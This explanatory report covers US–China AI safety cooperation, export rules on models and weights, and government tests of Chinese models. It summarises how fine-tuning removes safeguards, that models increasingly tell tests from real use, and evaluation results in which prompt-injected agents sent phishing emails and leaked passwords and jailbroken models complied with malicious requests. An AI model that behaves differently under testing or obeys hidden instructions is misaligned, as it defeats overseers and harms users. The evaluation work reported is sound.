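# US–China AI safety cooperation when models and weights cannot be shared

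## What does AI safety cooperation between the United States and China involve?

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. AI safety cooperation between them includes anything their governments, companies and researchers do, jointly or separately but in coordination, to reduce the harm these models could cause through accident or misuse. So far it has mostly consisted of scientific papers with authors from both countries, unofficial meetings of experts and a few statements by heads of state. Law, company policy and mistrust stop each side from giving the other access to its closed models.

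Official contact is thin. The two governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and then nothing for more than two years. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.)

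### Models, weights and access

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run, copy and alter the model. Weights are also expensive to produce. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

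A closed model is one whose developer does not release the weights. People use it through the developer's chat application or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send inputs and receive outputs over the internet. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call these models "open source", but most developers who release weights hold back the training data and code, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

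Access to a model's weights makes a large difference to a safety researcher. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text. The researcher cannot see whether the procedure involves one model or several, or whether there are extra steps before and after. With the weights and the code to run them, the researcher can calculate the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, for any input.

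Researchers who hold the weights can also study what happens inside the model while it works, a field called interpretability. They trace the internal activity that a sentence produces, then change parts of it and watch the output. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some research on interpretability and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) needs direct access to the weights, which an API alone does not give.

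Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Some developers offer fine-tuning through an API, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but they keep the altered model on their own machines and can monitor what customers do with it. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model however they like without anyone else knowing.

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also weaken its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, and a few rounds of fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo them. Safety researchers do this deliberately to find out what a malicious user could do with a model. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models as an attacker might and reported that the altered versions stayed below its high-capability thresholds. Fine-tuning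 can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used data had this effect.

The developer of a closed model can repair or withdraw it for every user at once, but nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. If an American or Chinese laboratory shared its weights with a partner in the other country for a safety project, it would in effect be giving the model away permanently and for any purpose.

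Much safety work can be done without access to a model's weights. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might ask a model expert questions about viruses, have it operate on a simulated computer network, or try to persuade it to answer a request it has refused. They can do all of this through an API. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Testers who cannot retrain the model also learn little about what it would do if its refusals were removed.

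The two countries have unequal access to each other's models. Chinese developers have become some of the most important suppliers of open-weight models, which American researchers can download and examine in detail. The leading American developers do not release the weights of their strongest models.

### Forms of cooperation

Much of the argument about whether the United States and China can cooperate depends on what people mean by "cooperation". Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use the word to cover both coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge a shared view, or when they agree on common goals and pursue them independently and in parallel. They collaborate when they pursue those goals through joint work.

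Their example of coordination is the Seoul ministerial statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed that they meant to guide AI towards good uses. The ministers set up no joint project to act on it. For collaboration they give the joint research and testing exercise of the American and British AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test advanced models. (Bucknall and colleagues concede that scholars have not settled on one meaning for any of these words.)

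The US and Chinese governments have mostly coordinated on AI safety rather than collaborated. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and in November 2024 their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step required either country to share a model. Joint testing like that done by the United States and Britain is much harder to imagine between the United States and China, since it usually means giving the partner some access to the system under test. But two laboratories can write a paper together about how to test models without either one giving the other access to its models.

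Researchers in the United States and China write more AI papers together than researchers in any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors. Most American safety research still has no foreign co-author, though, so joint work with China is a small share of it.

Talks can also be official or unofficial. Diplomats call official negotiations between governments Track 1. Track 2, a term coined by the American diplomat Joseph Montville in 1981, means informal contact between people who do not represent their governments, such as scholars, scientists and retired officials. Track 1.5 meetings fall in between and include both serving officials and outside experts.

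In May 2024, envoys met in Geneva for the first official US–China dialogue on AI, while a separate group of American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand for unofficial (Track 2) talks, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported. The National Security Council and the State Department led the Geneva talks for the United States and treated AI as a matter of national security and technology governance. China saw the talks more as one of several ways to steady the relationship, much like earlier dialogues on climate, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

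Track 2 dialogues let people try out ideas before their governments have a position. Brookings, a Washington think tank, runs one with Tsinghua University in Beijing and credits the dialogue's survival through bad periods to mutual interest rather than trust (Brookings, 2026). One weakness is that most participants in the AI dialogues have come from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or people from industry, as China-US Focus has noted. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also warns that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or unintentionally disclose capabilities.

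### Why rivals cooperate on a dangerous technology

Two countries competing for the lead in a technology can have reasons to help each other with parts of it that don't depend on goodwill. Bucknall and colleagues collect several such reasons from the history of these rivalries.

A country cannot manage some risks alone. For example, criminals use cryptocurrency to launder money across borders, and China and the United States have agreed to fight this jointly. An AI system developed in one country could likewise do harm in the other, however careful the second country's own developers are.

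Rivals also cooperate to make each other more predictable. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so that each could see what the other's forces were doing and had less cause to assume the worst. (The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so arrangements like this can lapse when relations sour.)

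Sharing costs is another motive for cooperation. The United States and Russia combined money and skills on the International Space Station, and several rival powers jointly fund the ITER fusion project. This seems the weakest of the reasons for cooperating on AI, because developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres and show no sign of needing a rival government's money.

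The last reason, and the most interesting for AI, is that a country that is ahead may gain by making its rival safer. In the early 1960s the United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. A Soviet warhead set off by accident or by a rogue officer could have started a war that destroyed both countries, so locks on Soviet weapons protected Americans too. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the transfer was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

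The case fits this problem well because the Americans could share a safety device without sharing a bomb or asking to see a Soviet one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an AI counterpart could be a technique that reliably stops a system from copying or improving itself without human approval. A country could share such a technique if it lowered the risk for everyone and revealed nothing sensitive.

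The second condition is the difficult one because some AI safety methods also make models better, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer, helped with safety and also improved performance. The precedent holds for safety methods that don't add capability, but the country in the lead has a reason to keep the others to itself. Sharing a design also doesn't show whether the other side has installed it.

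Sceptics in Washington doubt that the two governments have the same motives. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat who favours talks, sets out their case that Beijing has every incentive to concede little and let negotiations drag on, and that both governments may want the appearance of a dialogue more than its results. The two sides may also use the same words differently. "Secure and controllable" AI, for example, could refer to protecting users or to protecting domestic technology from foreign threats. Kimmel grants these points but still sees a range of topics on which cooperation would protect both countries.

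### The shared risks and the people involved

Three risks come up again and again in proposals for US–China talks.

- Loss of control: an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop it.
- Misuse by non-state actors: terrorists or criminals use a capable model to attack computer networks or to make a biological weapon.
- Mistaken attack: an AI system malfunctions, and the other country takes the failure for a deliberate hostile act and retaliates.

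Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua, is particularly concerned about the last of these. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that governments in a crisis may have too little time and information to tell an accident from an attack.

The two countries have emphasized different risks. When their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke mainly of keeping the most powerful models from non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chinese scholars writing that month raised a wider range of concerns, including loss of control, fraud, deepfakes and effects on employment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. One of them, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University,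 added that China would not accept risk-assessment rules defined by the United States alone. By November, Bessent's agenda had widened to include testing methods and a channel for incident alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The main actors are these:

- The White House, the State Department and the Treasury, which speak for the United States in official talks.
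- China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which announced the agreement to restart them.
- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, American developers of leading closed models.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, Chinese developers known for open-weight models.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that has co-written a framework for managing the risks of advanced models.
- Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise working on AI safety and governance, and the laboratory's co-author.
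- Brookings and Tsinghua University, hosts of a long-running Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security.
- The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.
- The AI safety institutes, several of which have changed their names (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute).

The United States and China continue to compete while they cooperate on AI safety. In November 2026, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and in the same interview he defended American limits on China's access to advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government proposes to hand over its country's closed models. What safety work can the two countries still do, in parallel or together, without sharing those models or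 their weights?

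## What do the two countries' rules stop people from sharing?

American and Chinese researchers can exchange published papers and discuss how to test a model without anyone's permission. Restrictions apply to unpublished code, access to running models and, above all, weights. They come from American export law, the terms American companies set for their customers, and Chinese law on exporting technology and data, and one of these may forbid something that another allows.

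### American export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and gives each an export control classification number (ECCN) that determines which destinations require a licence. Most unlisted commercial items fall into a residual category called EAR99. An American can normally send these to China without a licence, unless the recipient is on a restricted list or the sender knows of a prohibited use, such as in a biological weapon. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so university lawyers have reason to be cautious even with low-risk material.

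If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, US regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export, even though nothing crosses a border. Showing it on a screen or explaining it aloud is enough. The rule does not apply to colleagues who hold a US green card or have asylum. A licence is needed only if sending the same material to China would require one, so a colleague's nationality usually makes no difference for an EAR99 item.

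Most academic work falls outside the EAR because the rules exclude published material. This covers unclassified information that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, whether from a journal, an open conference or a website. The exclusion also lets a researcher send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author if the two intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it.

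A further exclusion covers fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion applies to the results of the research but not to its inputs. If a company lends a university the weights of a closed model for a safety study, the university can share its findings with anyone, but the weights remain subject to the EAR because the company never meant to publish them.

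The Entity List restricts recipients rather than items. It names foreign organisations, and anyone sending them items subject to the EAR needs a licence. For most Chinese entries, this includes EAR99 items. The list includes some AI organisations and several Chinese universities with military ties, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the AI developer now called Z.ai, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025.

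The Entity List restricts what Americans send to listed organisations, not what they receive from them, though people often mistake it for a ban on all contact. Published work is outside the EAR, whoever receives it. An American may read a paper from Beihang or download Z.ai's weights, but would need a licence to send either organisation proprietary code.

American universities also answer to the agencies that fund them. The Pentagon keeps its own list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to research, known as the 1286 list after the section of the law that created it. In August 2026 a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2026) reported that the Pentagon had told 30 universities to audit all their work with institutions on that list. Such an audit gives a university a reason to turn down a project even when the project is legal.

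### Chips and weights

The United States controls AI hardware more tightly than AI models. Exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and BIS normally refuses one for the most powerful chips. In January 2026 it began to consider applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, but it limits quantities and requires independent testing before shipment. Beijing then discouraged its own laboratories from buying the H200 to steer demand towards Chinese chips, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). These limits on chips do not restrict the exchange of results, but they do affect joint safety tests. A Chinese partner will often have less computing power for large tests, and an American partner cannot make up the difference by shipping hardware. An American partner would also need legal advice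 before running a joint test on Huawei's Ascend chips, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using them could break American law.

The United States briefly had a rule specifically controlling the export of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion calculations). It did not cover open-weight models. Sending the controlled weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in certain allied countries and a presumption of refusal for China.

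The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the administration had issued no replacement by August 2026. An American developer that wanted to lend its weights to a Chinese safety laboratory would therefore face no standing licence requirement specific to weights, but it would still have to check who the recipient was and how the recipient planned to use them. Whatever the law requires, the developers keep their weights secret for commercial reasons and for fear of theft.

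Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights, which seems right for published weights but is too strong for closed models. Chinese legal scholars whom they cite argue that uploading weights to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, counts as publication under American law, so American export rules do not stop Chinese models from spreading. But two months before Cheung and Wang wrote, the Commerce Department had controlled two closed models by letter.

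### The June 2026 order

Anthropic received the letter on the afternoon of 12 June 2026. It concerned Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the company's most capable models. The two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

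According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the government ordered the company to suspend all access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

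Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also complained that the letter gave no details.

Legally, the order was a licence requirement. BIS told Anthropic by letter that any foreign person would need a licence to use the models, according to S&P Global (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter without first publishing a rule.

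The order went well beyond the usual practice on deemed exports. It applied to citizens of every foreign country, so a British user lost access along with a Chinese one. It also covered use over the internet, where the customer never holds the model. In advisory opinions since 2009, BIS had treated remote use of software as a service that involves no export of the software. Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned that a company could unknowingly make a deemed export if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

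Safety testers lost access too. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and its foreign staff fell under the order like any other users. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, add that people born abroad make up as much as 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories. (The share whom an order like this locks out would be smaller, since many of them have become US citizens.)

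The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that BIS had reassessed the risk of diversion and that exports of either model, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence. Anthropic began to restore access the next day. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* later described Mythos 5 as still limited to selected American organisations. Mythos 5 had been a limited release from the start, so this may reflect Anthropic's choice of customers rather than any remaining order.

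Even critics of the order see a case for it. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. Anthropic also holds that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute. They object to how the government acted. The lasting effect for safety researchers is uncertainty. Neither model is restricted now, but anyone planning a year of work on an American model with foreign colleagues has to allow for another letter.

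### What the companies forbid

Even before the order, researchers in China had no permission to use Fable 5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not list mainland China among the places where they offer their models, and OpenAI began blocking API traffic from there in July 2024.

In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its terms to bar any company that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or through other firms, by companies headquartered in a country it does not serve. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore barred, even though Anthropic serves Singapore. The two main reasons it gave were that Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data or help the intelligence services, and that Chinese developers could use Claude to improve their own models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

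These are contract terms, so someone who breaks them risks losing an account or facing a civil claim, not prison. They depend on location and ownership, not citizenship. A Chinese doctoral student in California can open a Claude account, but a professor in Beijing can't. An American friend who lends the professor a login also breaks the terms, because Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to share accounts.

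A developer's own terms are the easiest barrier to lower because the developer can waive them. Under the law as it stood after 30 June, an American company could have given a Chinese safety laboratory supervised API access without seeking a US government licence, provided the laboratory was not on the Entity List.

### Chinese rules on technology and data

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry keep a catalogue of export-controlled technologies. According to MOFCOM's answers to journalists on the 2025 revision, nobody may export a technology in the prohibited class, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. Exporters need no licence for technologies outside the catalogue, but they must register the contract.

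AI first entered the catalogue in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump signed an order against ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, MOFCOM responded to the order by restricting the export of technology for personalised recommendations, among other things. The change gave Beijing a say in any forced sale of TikTok's algorithm.

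China regulates data under other laws, chiefly the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021. An organisation must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before sending "important data" abroad. Important data is, roughly, data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. Sending large collections of personal information abroad also requires an assessment or a standard contract. In March 2024 the regulator relaxed these rules and exempted data from academic cooperation if it contains neither personal information nor important data.

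Most safety tests should qualify for that exemption, since they consist of invented questions and a model's answers. Logs of real users' conversations would not qualify so easily. Tests on sensitive subjects, such as attacks on a Chinese power grid, are uncertain cases because a Chinese researcher may have trouble finding out in advance whether officials would consider the results important data.

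By mid-2026 Beijing was considering controls on the models themselves. At a round table of China's Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology, while frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology at the core of national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to stop developers from publishing any weights that could help someone make a biological weapon or find flaws in computer systems. MOFCOM also held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting the strongest models. Officials there suggested that leaking or stealing AI technology could become a national security offence, as Cheung and Wang recount. The talks also covered foreign takeovers of Chinese AI firms and the manufacture abroad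 of Chinese-designed chips, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

Meanwhile, Chinese developers kept publishing model weights. Moonshot AI uploaded the full weights of its new model, Kimi K3, on 27 July, a day early.

### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026) proposes to add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI: large models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment.

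A few of the draft's AI entries are outright bans. Developers could not export the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, or agents built for defence and critical infrastructure. Other models would need a licence if they have 2 trillion or more parameters (weights) or certain world-leading capabilities, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

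The draft's exemptions leave room for large Chinese open-weight releases above the size threshold. The controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so anyone may keep using the copies of Kimi K3 that Moonshot released in July. Future open releases qualify for automatic licences, according to a Caixin report on the 40 technologies (2026). In Xinhua's account of the ministry's briefing (Xie and Huang, 2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson said the procedure was almost the same as exporting as soon as one files. The draft is less strict than Chen's proposal, which would have put frontier models through a security assessment first.

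From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, Chinese organisations must register before exporting any technology on the draft list. MOFCOM counts licensing a technology for use abroad as an export, and requires the exporter to name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

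For now, the new rules do not stop open-weight releases. Through them, the government learns who is about to publish what, and it could make the procedure stricter later. The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies, so a developer whose model fell under one of the bans would have no licence to apply for.

The two governments differ in what they restrict. The Commerce Department's June letter cut off people who only used a model over the internet. China's draft does not restrict access through APIs, websites or apps, even for restricted models, but it does control installing those models on servers abroad, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported. An American tester can therefore keep querying a large closed Chinese model through its API, but could not have a copy to examine in the United States unless the developer obtained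 a licence.

Joint research gets favourable treatment in principle. Xie and Huang list joint development that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards, among the activities that qualify for automatic licences. However, some of the controlled technologies are close to what safety researchers build. The draft bans the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restricts AI tools that help to find software vulnerabilities. Testing whether a model can write malware might require such tools. A Chinese laboratory could probably tell a foreign partner how its model scored, but might not be able to send the tools used in the test.

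MOFCOM describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. It says it is worried that non-state actors or malicious organisations could obtain dangerous AI technology, which is close to what Bessent had said about American models in May. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia whom Chan quotes, thinks the revision can be seen as a response to Western countries' own restrictions, and both explanations could be true.

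Washington added its own restriction that month, telling federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry called the order discriminatory, urged the United States to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, and protested against recent American sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing trade secrets. Sanctions can forbid dealings that export law would allow, so an American researcher has to check a Chinese developer's name against sanctions lists as well as the Entity List.

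### A joint project, act by act

Suppose a researcher at a university in California and another at a Chinese university that is not on the Entity List want to test how easily users can get AI models to give dangerous help. Neither works for a government or takes government money for this project, and they plan to publish. The table shows their legal position as of early December 2026. It is a guide to how the rules fit together, not legal advice.

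| Act | Status | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send a published paper | Free | The EAR do not cover published work, and China's draft leaves out technology that is already public. |
| Share unpublished test code | Free if they intend to publish it, otherwise possibly licensed | Code that the authors keep secret is subject to the EAR, and the need for a licence depends on what it does. The Chinese researcher may have to register a tool for finding software flaws. |
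| Lend a Claude or ChatGPT account to the colleague in China | Barred by contract | The companies forbid account sharing and do not serve mainland China. |
| Show a closed model's weights to a Chinese national in California | Unclear | No ECCN has been specific to weights since May 2025, but the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter. The developer's own secrecy rules would normally forbid it anyway. |
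| Download a Chinese open-weight model | Free for most people | Federal civilian agencies may not use Chinese AI products, and sanctions may cover some developers. |
| Bring in a partner at a listed university | Free for published research, licensed for most other transfers | The Entity List restricts items subject to the EAR. Funders and universities may object to the partnership regardless. |
| Send results on biological misuse | Free for scores they will publish, licensed or unclear for details | Detailed answers may contain controlled technology. China plans to ban the export of some pathogen technology. |

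Working with the listed university is more awkward than the table shows. The three researchers could design a test from public sources and publish it together without a licence. But joint work involves many small favours, such as sending a colleague a proprietary program or fixing a fault in code the colleague means to keep private, and each could count as an export. A cautious American partner would put everything in a public repository from the start.

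That solution fails for the biological results. Suppose one of the models gives correct, detailed instructions for making a virus more dangerous. The researchers can publish that it failed the test. But to check each other's judgement, they would want to read the answers, and the EAR require a licence to send China technology for producing many pathogens and toxins. Publishing the answers would take them outside the EAR, but it would also make them available to the people the test was meant to guard against.

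The Chinese researcher has a similar problem. MOFCOM intends to place technology related to pathogenic microorganisms in the prohibited class, according to the full text of its briefing published by Wallstreetcn (2026). The automatic licences for joint research do not cover prohibited technologies. The two researchers could still agree on a scoring method, test it on harmless questions and tell each other how often each model failed, without sharing the dangerous answers.

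## What can each side learn from models the other has already released?

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so American and British testers can learn a lot about them. Researchers in China can download a few American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but are not allowed to use the most capable ones.

At least one American company has also tried to identify Chinese users who get round the ban. In April 2026 Anthropic added hidden code to its programming tool, Claude Code, to detect them, according to *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese writing about AI. After users discovered the code, Anthropic said it had wanted to prevent distillation and would remove the code. Alibaba told its staff to remove all Claude software from their computers. A Chinese safety researcher using Claude through a foreign server would probably have looked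 much like the users Anthropic was trying to catch.

Chinese developers may not keep releasing their models' weights either. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 closed before promising in July 2026 to release the weights of Qwen 3.8. Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in Shanghai that month, but the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's newsletter *AI Under Heaven* points out that Chinese officials have used this slogan since 2017 for many kinds of technology sharing. The slogan does not commit them to keeping the best models open.

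### American and British tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs most government tests of Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of scored tasks.

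DeepSeek's models did badly on the safety tests. One test measured hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow the malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent.

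In December 2025 CAISI published a narrower evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, comparing it with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and earlier DeepSeek models. Kimi matched or beat the American models on some mathematics tests but trailed GPT-5 on hacking. CAISI also measured political censorship and found that Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. It reported nothing on jailbreaks or hijacking, so the evaluation does little to show whether Kimi's safeguards work.

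In May 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro to estimate how far China was behind, using a method from the scoring of school exams. The method assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Fitting this formula to the results of 35 models gave each model one ability score, and V4 Pro's was close to that of GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had roughly 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

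In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performs as well as American models only two months old. CAISI (2026) found that the model did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some with secret questions. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so its assessment is more convincing than DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek cannot check the result on PortBench, a programming test, because CAISI has not published the questions.

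Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a more mixed result in July. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

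Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has concentrated on hacking. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the two models four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. An attempt on one of the networks cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

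The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had launched the model as an online service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, before the weights were out, and could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. One was ExploitBench, in which a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and tries to turn each into an attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

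The other main test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with no defenders and a deliberate 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) takes this as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has a way in. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

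| Chinese model | Testers and date | Hacking test | Score (%) | American comparison (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Cybench | 40 | 74 (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimated from part of the test) | 71 (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39 | 71 (GPT-5.5) |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | ExploitBench | 32 | 76 (average of leading models) |

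Shen (2026) reports the last American figure in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the institutes did not name the models behind it. The institutes also tested the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. Outsiders can get that kind of access to a closed model only if the developer agrees. They can therefore repeat the Chinese half of the comparison but not the American half.

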